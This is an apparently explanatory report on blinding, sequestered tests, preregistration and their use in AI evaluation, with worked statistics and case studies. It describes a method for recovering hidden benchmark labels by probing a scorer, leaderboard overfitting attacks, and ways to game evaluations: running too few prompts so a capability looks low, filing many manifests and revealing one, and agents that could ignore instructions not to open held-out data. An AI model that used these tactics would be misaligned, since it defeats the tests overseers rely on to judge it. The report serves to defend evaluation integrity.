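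Another method shifts the result by a secret amount. For *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025), a program added such an offset to the microwave frequency in an experiment on short-lived atoms. The researchers could fit their curve but couldn't tell whether the result agreed with earlier measurements. After the analysis, they opened the file containing the offset, which was −1,926 Hz. People who wrote the blinding program or held its password were not allowed to do the analysis.

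In *KiDS-Legacy* (2026), a study of how matter bends light from distant galaxies, the team's software read the true data once and encrypted them immediately. Someone outside the core team held the only decryption key. The researchers then worked on several versions of the data without knowing which was the true one.

Blinding lets researchers change their plans safely. Near the end of the unblinding process for *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026), several checks failed. The researchers investigated, repeated the blinded analysis three times and dropped one group of galaxies before they knew how this would affect the result. Some mistakes can still go unnoticed until after unblinding. *UNIONS-3500 Weak Lensing* (2026) found a bug only at that point, disclosed it and reran the analysis without changing anything else.

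The company could do something similar by having an outsider shuffle the 100 labels. Its engineers could then debug the scoring program and decide how to handle unreadable output without learning which answers the grader gets wrong.

*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) applies blinding to AI agents. The agents begin with simulated data and then analyse 10% of the real data. A person reviews their draft and a checklist before allowing them to use the rest. Until then, the agents have instructions not to open it. This is weaker protection than encryption, because an agent that ignores or misreads the instructions may still be able to open the file.

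### Sequestered tests

A developer can also send its system to someone who runs it on private data and returns only the results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. As NIST (2026) describes it, data providers contribute a private dataset and a task, and model providers submit models for NIST to test.

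NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all on images. One has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, another has 10,000 on checking genetic variants, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public-safety events. NIST posts results for every submitted system and names the organisation behind it, so a developer can't hide its failures.

AITE is still small. It launched with results for a single example model, and NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Sequestering the data doesn't stop every leak, since each published score reveals something about the labels.

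### How scores reveal labels

Suppose an outsider holds the company's 100 labels and reports the exact number of errors for any list of verdicts. The company first submits "correct" for every answer and learns that it made 38 errors. It then changes the first verdict to "wrong". If the count falls to 37, the first label is "wrong", and if it rises to 39, the label is "correct". By repeating this for other answers, the company knows every label after 100 submissions without seeing the file.

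In a machine-learning competition, a submission is just a list of labels and can include information from earlier scores, as Blum and Hardt point out in *The Ladder* (2015). Kaggle therefore uses one part of the hidden test set for the public leaderboard during a contest and a separate part for the final ranking.

The majority vote of coin-tossing graders described earlier also works on leaderboards. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports a similar attack on 1,000 hidden labels that raised the score from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions.

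Ordinary use of a hidden test set leaks information about its labels more slowly, but the leaks accumulate. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems that solve puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. With a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 candidates, even a perfect score on 100 tasks couldn't certify an error rate of at most 10%.

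Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin. With a margin of 3 percentage points, changing one verdict in 100 would reveal nothing. The number of labels needed grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions.

Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this works less well when a leaderboard reports several scores. A submission can then set a record under one weighting of the tasks but not others, so the leaderboard has many more occasions to publish a result. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of labels needed can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. A hundred times as many submissions would need about ten times as many labels.

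They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each question. In one version, the leaderboard showed only new records for the overall score. In the other, it showed the task scores of any submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. The table shows how often the attacker's final entry came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones.

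| Benchmark | Overall records only | Scores on each task |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM | 61.2% | 100% |

The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, far more than most developers would make. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. The Kaggle results described earlier suggest that it often does little harm. An outsider who holds the company's labels should still return only "pass" or "fail", and no more times than the plan allows.

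### Committing to a manifest

To show outsiders that it wrote its manifest before the test, the company can publish a fingerprint of the file:

1. Write the manifest in a canonical form, so that the same content always produces exactly the same bytes.
2. Compute a hash of those bytes. SHA-256, a common method, turns any file into 64 characters. Changing one digit of the file gives a completely different hash, and the method is designed to make it infeasible to find two files with the same one.
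3. Send the hash to an independent party, which adds the time and signs the result.
4. Run the test.
5. Publish the manifest with the results.
6. Let anyone recompute the hash and compare it with the time-stamped one.

Cüneyt Öztürk's PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest), from 2026, is an open format for doing this. Öztürk describes it in the documentation for falsify, the program that implements it. A PRML file has nine required fields, including the metric, the pass mark, a hash of the dataset and the random seed. None of them is for a list of candidates or a failure probability, so the company would have to hash its longer manifest as well.

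In the documentation's example, a user locks a file that requires an accuracy of at least 0.85, and the file's hash begins with 9cb2a71b. The model scores 0.934 and the program reports "PASS". If the user then lowers the required accuracy to 0.80, the hash changes to one beginning with 77559d46 and the program reports "TAMPERED", even though the model would have passed either way.

The canonical form is hard to define because programs may differ in whether they treat two spellings of a number or date as the same. PRML's maker wrote the program in Python and then in three other languages. *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML* recounts that each new version exposed a different error in the specification. The maker was still publishing corrections in November 2026.

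A hash can also reveal the contents of a short manifest. A rival who knows everything except the pass mark can hash the file with each plausible value until one matches. To prevent this, Gracia added 16 random bytes, called a salt, to each line of the two latest lists before hashing it. Revealing a line and its salt later proves what that line contained without exposing the rest.

### What a time stamp leaves open

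A time-stamped hash proves that a particular text existed by a particular time, but not that nobody had seen the labels by then. A company could read all 100 labels, write a manifest to fit them, and still get a genuine time stamp.

It also doesn't prove that the company filed only one manifest. If the company files 20, each naming a different grader, and later reveals only one that passed, the risk is the same 38% as in the earlier example of picking the best of 20. PRML's maker acknowledges this limit in documentation reproduced on Pkg Stats' *falsify-js*.

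One defence is to count every attempt. Gracia's withdrawn lists keep their time stamps, and a later manifest records each withdrawal. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, counts every audit started, even if it never finishes, against an error budget fixed in advance.

A time stamp also doesn't show that the test complied with the manifest or took place after it was filed. The PRML program takes the accuracy figure from whoever ran the test. Stronger evidence would come from making the test depend on something that did not exist when the company filed. For example, the manifest could state that next Saturday's lottery numbers will determine which 100 answers people mark. The company could not have tested on that sample before Saturday.

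### Local records and outside clocks

Many researchers rely on Git, a program that records changes to files, to show when they wrote their plans. The repository for *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), for example, shows a plan saved at 22:41 on 12 August 2026 and the first data at 23:58. The paper states that a hash can show that a document hasn't changed, but not when someone wrote it. Git doesn't solve this, because it takes the time from the user's own computer, and the user can set that clock to any time.

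*Layered Mutability* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness. Its plan was stored in a private repository, so outsiders have only the researchers' word for the date. The researchers intended to use a public time-stamping service for their next study.

An outside timestamp can prove that a plan came before the results only if researchers wait for the timestamp before producing any results. In Gracia's *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), a free service recorded the hash of each plan in the Bitcoin blockchain. For three steps of the study, the record appeared 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the only evidence that those plans came first is Gracia's own logs. New Bitcoin blocks appear about every ten minutes on average, so waiting for confirmation would have delayed the work very little.

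Local records are still worth keeping because they contain details that no outside registry collects, including evidence of mistakes.

### A broken embargo

*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (Marincat, September 2026) reports a careful preregistration that partly failed. Marincat trained 60 small systems, each built from four linked calls to a language model, to test whether hiding part of the input from each call helps the system combine familiar arithmetic operations in new ways.

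Marincat fixed the code and decision rules, hashed 38 files and put them in a public repository. Software Heritage, an independent archive of source code, took a copy on 11 September. Marincat drew the random seed used to generate the test problems only after that copy was made. It also archived the expected file hashes, seeds and test sizes there before training began.

The plan required all 60 systems to finish training before the main test began. But the software tested each system as soon as it finished training, so 59 of the 60 evaluations took place before the last system was ready. The file times in the study's records showed this, and Marincat disclosed that someone could have inspected the results before the final verdict.

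The manifest also mistakenly listed 1,224 cases for a secondary test. The frozen evaluation program used 2,448, because there were four sets of wordings and the manifest assumed two. An automatic check detected the mismatch and stopped the analysis. Marincat corrected the number on 12 September, and the program that produced the verdict started 33 seconds after the correction was filed. These times come from Git and the computer's logs, which Marincat does not treat as third-party evidence.

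The correction was probably harmless. The frozen program determined the number of cases regardless of the results, and no score changed. The broken embargo matters more, because someone who sees early results can stop training, drop a system or rerun a disappointing one. Marincat reports that none of this happened and that reruns followed only logged equipment failures. But some records of machine checks and duplicate audits are missing, so outsiders can't verify everything.

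Early access is unlikely to have produced the main result, because the effect was so large. At least 11 of 12 matched pairs had to show a gain in accuracy of 20 percentage points or more. All 12 did, with a smallest gain of 39 points and a median of about 85. In Marincat's previous study, accuracy missed the required 70% by only 0.12 points, so one favourable rerun might have changed the verdict. The software could not have started early if another person had held an encrypted copy of the test problems.

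### Checking someone else's guarantee

Suppose a supplier offers the company a ready-made grader and claims that its error rate is below 5%. As evidence, the supplier cites a test in which the grader made 4 errors on 200 answers, which gives a 95% upper bound of 4.5% on the error rate. The supplier also has a manifest that names this grader and the test, with a genuine time stamp of 3 March.

The company should first ask when the labels became readable, and to whom. It learns that people finished marking the answers on 10 February and saved the labels in a folder that two of the supplier's engineers could open. The time stamp is from three weeks later, so it can't show that the labels had no influence.

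Next, it should count the candidates that the supplier tried, including those it abandoned. The engineers' records show ten prompts with three thresholds each, or 30 candidates. Without such records, the company could work out how many candidates the supplier could have tried with the claim still holding. A grader with a true error rate of 5% has a 2.6% chance of making 4 or fewer errors in 200 answers. With two such candidates, the union bound on the chance that at least one does this well is already 5.3%, so the claim holds only if the supplier tried one.

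The company can then recompute the bound with the true count. Dividing δ among 30 candidates raises the upper bound from 4.5% to 6.9%, which is above the supplier's 5%. Even the 6.9% bound is valid only if the engineers wrote all 30 candidates without using the labels.

A simulation can show how often the selected grader would make few errors by luck alone. The company repeats the supplier's whole procedure on 30 imaginary graders that each have a true error rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, the best one makes 4 or fewer errors 55% of the time. If the three thresholds for each prompt produce identical errors, the figure is 24%. If all 30 graders make the same errors, it is 2.6%. The company can narrow this range by checking how much the real candidates' errors overlap.

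Shuffling the labels shows how well the best candidate would do if none had any skill. Gracia kept the rankings from every method tried during development, shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times and recorded the best method's score each time. The best score from chance was 47 successes out of 120, compared with 85 for the chosen program. Luck in picking a method therefore can't explain the whole result, although it can still inflate the score. In an earlier version, choosing the best combination after seeing the scores gave 88 successes, while the same procedure run blind gave 82.

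Finally, the company should test the frozen grader on fresh labels that the supplier has never seen. Suppose the grader makes 9 errors in 200 new answers, which gives an upper bound of 7.7% on its error rate. That bound is too high to support the supplier's claim of less than 5%, but the observed rate of 4.5% doesn't disprove the claim. The bound is below the company's own limit of 10%, so the company can certify the grader for its own use if it fixed that limit and its plan for a single test before opening the new labels.

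## What preregistration has achieved in science and in AI evaluation

The company's manifest is a form of preregistration, the practice of recording hypotheses, methods and decision rules, with a date, before anyone knows the results. Medical researchers have registered trials on a large scale since about 2000, and psychologists took up the practice in the 2010s, so both fields can compare preregistered studies with others. AI researchers started later and have only a handful of small studies to draw on.

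### Heart trials before and after registration

The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of medical trials, in 2000. When researchers register a trial, they specify in advance its primary outcome, the measurement that decides whether the treatment worked. In a 2015 paper in *PLOS ONE*, Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

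| Published | Trials | Significant benefit on the primary outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2000 or later | 25 | 2 (8%) |

Chance would very rarely produce a gap this large. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the researchers running those 25 trials had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have claimed success in about half of them, close to the earlier rate.

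Registration began for all these trials at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over those decades, so a new drug had to improve on better existing treatment. Researchers may also have found the most effective treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations, industry funding and the use of placebo controls, and neither accounted for the drop.

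### Positive results in psychology

Some journals offer a stricter form of preregistration called a Registered Report. The journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Among the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the Registered Reports.

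The 96% is hard to believe by itself. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, the experiments would need, on average, a 96% chance of detecting an effect. Few psychology experiments are that sensitive, so many negative results must have gone unpublished or turned positive during analysis.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Replications explain little of it. People often replicate findings they doubt, and the 41 replications among the Registered Reports were positive 39% of the time, but the 30 reports that tested new ideas were positive only 50% of the time. Researchers might also choose this format for their riskier ideas, since a negative result will still be published.

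Ordinary preregistration, without the promise to publish, has a weaker record. Vaccaro cites three studies as early evidence that preregistered work reports smaller effects and more negative results. The first is the study by Scheel and colleagues. In the second, from 2019, Schäfer and Schwarz found a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in others, although the two groups covered different questions. The third, from 2024, does not support the claim. Van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered, and found no difference in the share of positive results or the size of effects. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, and more of them included an advance calculation of the sample size needed.

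The journal's promise to publish may explain much of this. With an ordinary preregistration, a researcher can still abandon a study that fails, and a journal can still reject it.

### Departures from the plan

Researchers often depart from their preregistered plans without saying so. Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 studies with a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation, 15 disclosed some and nine disclosed none. The most common changes were to sample sizes, exclusion rules and statistical analyses.

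Medical trials also depart from their registered plans, even though medicine has longer experience with preregistration. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared the reported and registered outcomes of 67 trials in five leading medical journals, and found 58 trials with discrepancies that needed correcting. They wrote to the journals about each one, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

Departing from a registered plan can improve a study, for example when the planned analysis turns out to contain a mistake. Registration lets readers judge the change, but someone has to compare the paper with the plan, and reviewers often don't.

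The best-known recent case involved leading advocates of preregistration. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko et al., 2023) described how four laboratories discovered 16 new effects and then tested them again in all four. It reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, and credited practices that included preregistration and large samples. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. The laboratories had preregistered their individual experiments but, contrary to what the paper stated, not the measures and analyses behind the claim in its title. The journal also concluded that the researchers had chosen some of those measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The researchers accepted that the statement about preregistration was wrong, called it an honest mistake, and stood by their findings.

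The statement that a study was preregistered is too vague to rely on, so a company buying a certified system should check that the preregistered plan names the exact claim on the certificate.

### The critics' case

Some psychologists think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Szollosi and colleagues argue that a prediction is informative when a good theory requires it. If a theory is loose enough to fit almost any result, registering and confirming one prediction teaches a researcher little about the theory. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, who support preregistration, largely accept this. In 2021 they compared preregistration to random assignment, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for credible science but still prevents a particular kind of error.

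The objection is weaker for a certificate, because the binomial test doesn't depend on a theory of why the grader makes mistakes. It still applies to the choice of what to count, because preregistering a plan doesn't fix labels that measure correctness badly.

Critics also worry that plans discourage exploration, since many discoveries come from noticing something unexpected. Defenders usually reply that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. Vaccaro adds that a surprise reported this way, and then confirmed in a registered follow-up, is more credible than one presented as if it had been predicted all along. Vaccaro is right about the evidence but assumes that journals will publish results with the less impressive label.

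The best-documented complaint is that plans are vague. In 2020, Bakker and colleagues compared registrations written on a detailed form with ones written more freely. The plans on the detailed form ruled out more choices but still left many open. Forms can be improved, so this finding supports requiring more specific plans, with entries like those in the company's manifest.

### A two-part form for predictive models

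Preregistration is awkward to apply in machine learning, where people usually choose a model by trying several. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, proposed splitting the plan in two. Before any training, researchers write down the question, outcome, input features, data, measures of success and baseline methods. After training but before opening the test data, they record the final model, any changes to the first part, and whether anyone has already used the test data.

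The first part is needed because a researcher can make a problem look easy before touching the test set. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be right almost 100% of the time, because very few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result and claim to have solved the problem.

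Six PhD students tried the form. They had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to a single choice. One had registered a plan to fill in missing values with the mean and later decided the most common value would be better, but kept to the mean because of the plan.

The researchers then asked the students what they would do if accuracy on the test data was disappointing. After an explanation of preregistration and an hour of practice with it, three of the six still described steps that would use the test data again, such as changing the model's settings and retesting. With so few students and no comparison group, the trial can't show whether the form reduces bias, but it does show how natural it is to reuse test data. Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, warned in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that registration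 is "still an honor system" and shouldn't be treated as a stamp of good science.

### Experiments with AI agents

By 2026, many researchers were running behavioural experiments on language models, giving them economic games or moral dilemmas as they would give them to people. Vaccaro's paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists 31 choices that such a researcher could adjust until the result looks right. They fall into seven groups:

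| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Choice of agent | Model version, randomness settings, limits on length and time |
| Tools and environment | Memory, available tools, number of agents |
| Prompt | Wording, worked examples, order of instructions |
| Design | Tasks, scenarios, number of answers per condition |
| Processing of answers | Treatment of refusals, rules for retrying |
| Analysis | Measure of success, statistical test, exclusions |
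| Reporting | Which models, prompts and pilot tests to mention |

Most of these choices exist in psychology in some form, but each new version of a psychology experiment costs money and takes weeks of work. With a language model, a new version takes seconds and costs pennies. Ordinary benchmarks are also cheap to rerun, but their questions and measures are usually fixed. Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents are especially exposed because they are both cheap and flexible.

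Low cost can also be an argument against preregistration. Horton and colleagues (2023), who use language models to simulate economic behaviour, see little benefit in registering an experiment that anyone can run for a dollar in half a minute, because readers who doubt the result can rerun it with other prompts. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes researchers more likely to search through many versions without reporting it, and that published code shows only the version they kept. She points to reviews of medical literature, which researchers now commonly register even though they cost almost nothing to reanalyse. Her reply seems stronger where readers have no time to check. A registered plan would add less if dozens of groups reran each experiment with new prompts.

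Researchers can still report results selectively when they test several models. Vaccaro's simulated study of anchoring used nine models, which can form 84 groups of three. A researcher could pick the three models where an effect was strongest and report that it appears "across three models." Vaccaro proposes listing every model and prompt variant beforehand and reporting all of them.

### Preregistering for the next model

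A psychologist who writes a plan before recruiting volunteers can't have seen their answers. An existing language model gives no such protection, because a researcher can run an experiment on it many times before filing the plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest using a model that does not exist yet:

1. Develop the whole procedure on current models.
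2. Register it, with a rule that decides which future models are eligible.
3. Wait until a company releases an eligible model.
4. Run the registered procedure on the first one.

The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It might list model families and set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. It should also include a cutoff for dropping a model that returns too many unreadable answers.

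Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in which there was nothing to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the researchers assumed that none were. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the second should have come out lower about half the time.

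The researchers wrote 11 configurations, which differed in wording, examples, randomness settings and whether the model saw one item or ten at a time. Some wordings nudged the model towards the false result. A configuration counted as "hacking" a model if, under it, the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

The researchers first ran everything on 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On 25 March 2026 they registered the configurations, thresholds and eligibility rule. Six days later, xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. The researchers tested it and the next five eligible releases.

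| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of hacking, all 20 models | 23 | 44 |
| Did not carry over to the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Cases in the preregistered test | 1 | 6 |
| Did not carry over to Grok 4.20 | 1 | 5 |

The percentages combine models from before and after the plan. The preregistered test covers seven cases, and six of them (86%) did not carry over. If the cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 49% to 97%.

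Thomas and colleagues also disclose a small departure from the plan. The seven cases come from GPT-5.4, the last model released before the registration, but the plan did not list it among the models already tested. The departure did not make the result look better. GPT-5.3 Chat, the model released just before GPT-5.4, had five cases of hacking, and none of them carried over to Grok 4.20.

The larger uncertainty is how much real hacking there was to prevent. In the food-diary task, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) reached 53%. Configurations that reached 53% on one model did so on the next model 27% of the time, barely above the overall rate, so past success hardly mattered. Chance could produce much of this, since a fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads 31% of the time. A conventional one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%, and only two of the 184 results reached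 that. Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold deliberately to detect small shifts.

The peer reviews are better evidence that some tricks transfer between models. Of all usable results, 12% reached the 3% threshold, but among configurations that had reached it on the previous model, 26% reached it again on the next.

Both patterns fit the account of selection given earlier. Moving to a new model removes the advantage of picking the luckiest configuration, but a single test still has its own error rate, which is high if the threshold is low.

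Thomas and colleagues tested several ways a researcher might defeat the protocol, such as registering the configuration with the strongest false effect on the current model, or the one that had worked on the most models so far. In at least 60% of cases, the false effect still failed to carry over. Within each company's models, the figure was at least 50%, though the numbers were small. They also resampled the diaries to create real effects of known size, and these replicated on the next model about as often as in a second run on the same model.

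Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of only about ten days for an eligible model. But waiting without a plan offers little protection, because four of the six later models could still be hacked by at least one configuration. Private plans are another weak point, because a company can file 20 manifests and reveal only one.

The company couldn't use this method to avoid collecting new labels, because a prompt written to fix the grader's mistakes on the 100 marked answers might help the next model on those same answers too.

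### A benchmark that lists its deviations

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) is a useful example of disclosure. The benchmark tests whether language models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. Gringras registered eight hypotheses before collecting the 3,600 main responses from six models across 60 scenarios. An appendix lists each registered test, the test as run, and the difference between them.

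| Registered | As run |
|---|---|
| Detailed scoring of every main response | 245 of the 3,600 scored |
| No pilot data in the analysis | 540 of the 785 detailed scores come from a pilot |
| No system prompt | A one-line system prompt |
| Empty responses excluded from the first hypothesis | Empty responses given the worst score |
| Check the detailed scores against physicians | Not done |

These are serious departures, and the list lets readers see which results depend on them. For example, the first hypothesis was that every model leaves out important information. All six models met the test in the analysis as run, but only five did under the registered analysis, the exception being GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08).

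The missing check against physicians' scores may matter more. The plan was to revise the detailed scoring instructions if physicians disagreed too much with the results, but only seven responses have both kinds of score. On a scale from 0 to 4, where higher means a more harmful omission, those seven averaged 1.43 under the detailed scoring and 0.14 and 0.00 from the two physicians. Part of the gap is due to the physicians using a different marking guide, and seven responses are too few to support a conclusion.

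The main finding, that models give patients less than they give doctors, also appears under a separate AI judge, though the average gap falls from 0.38 to 0.22. The appendix lets readers work out which claims the preregistration still covers. Without it, "preregistered" in the benchmark's title would suggest firmer evidence than the benchmark provides.

### Uptake and official guidance

Few AI evaluations seem to have a public plan, but nobody has a good count. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public records on 635 benchmarks and 5,816 models. Its format has a field for a preregistration link, and 0.0% of the benchmarks had that field filled in.

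That figure is a better measure of what the records contain than of what evaluators do. Reuel and colleagues built their collection from published results and left out decisions made before a test, which they expect other systems to document. Most of their sources have no obvious place for a link to a plan. The same records omit the temperature setting for 93.9% of results, so a plan could also have existed without being recorded.

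A specialised format may help. Carro, Burnell and colleagues have proposed PREP-Eval, a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. Reuel and colleagues, who listed it as a manuscript under review, hope to link their records to it once it is in use.

Government guidance is at an early stage too. In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The announcement puts objectives first but doesn't mention preregistration, so a developer could follow that order without publishing a plan.

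### When testers must keep improving the prompt

Some evaluations test what a model could do if misused, such as carry out a cyberattack. A weak prompt can make a capable model look harmless, so testers keep improving the prompts, tools and time limits, a process called capability elicitation. This appears to conflict with preregistration, because a plan that freezes the first prompt could lead testers to wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

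IatroBench shows how a fixed setting can hide a model's knowledge. Gringras limited every response to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text). GPT-5.2 returned nothing for about a third of the questions framed as coming from doctors. Of its 86 empty responses, 85 had used the whole limit, so they provide almost no evidence about its medical knowledge.

When testers pick the most successful attack, luck makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose they try 20 prompts on 100 dangerous tasks, and the model's true success rate with each prompt is 10%. If the results are independent, the best prompt will appear to succeed about 16% of the time. Overestimating the danger is usually a safer mistake than overestimating a grader's reliability, which happens when the company picks its best grader.

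The greater risk is that the testers don't try hard enough. A developer that wants a low score can stop after three mediocre prompts. A plan can prevent this by fixing the amount of effort instead of the prompt. It might require testers to try at least 50 prompts, with a stated budget for each attempt, and to continue until ten prompts in a row bring no improvement. Vaccaro's template would allow this, since it accepts staged designs if the researcher writes the decision rules beforehand.

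Using separate tasks for development and testing resolves most of the remaining conflict. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an example protocol in 2024 in which testers improve the system on development tasks and then run it on different test tasks. Tuning labels and certification labels are separated in the same way. If the final prompt succeeds on 4 of 100 independent test tasks, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 8.9%, however many prompts the testers tried on the development tasks.

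The testers could also run all 20 prompts on the test tasks and declare the model within a 10% limit only if every prompt passes. As with several requirements on one grader, they wouldn't need to divide δ by 20, provided they fixed the list before the test. However, requiring every prompt to pass makes harmless models more likely to fail. If each prompt's true success rate is 3% and the results are independent, all 20 pass only about 2% of the time. This gives the developer a reason to propose a short list, so someone else should set its minimum length.

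Neither method covers a prompt that nobody has thought of. If an attacker finds a better one a month after the test, the 8.9% bound would still be correct for the old prompt but wouldn't apply to the new one. A plan for this kind of evaluation should therefore state how much effort went into finding the prompt and what discovery would require a new test.
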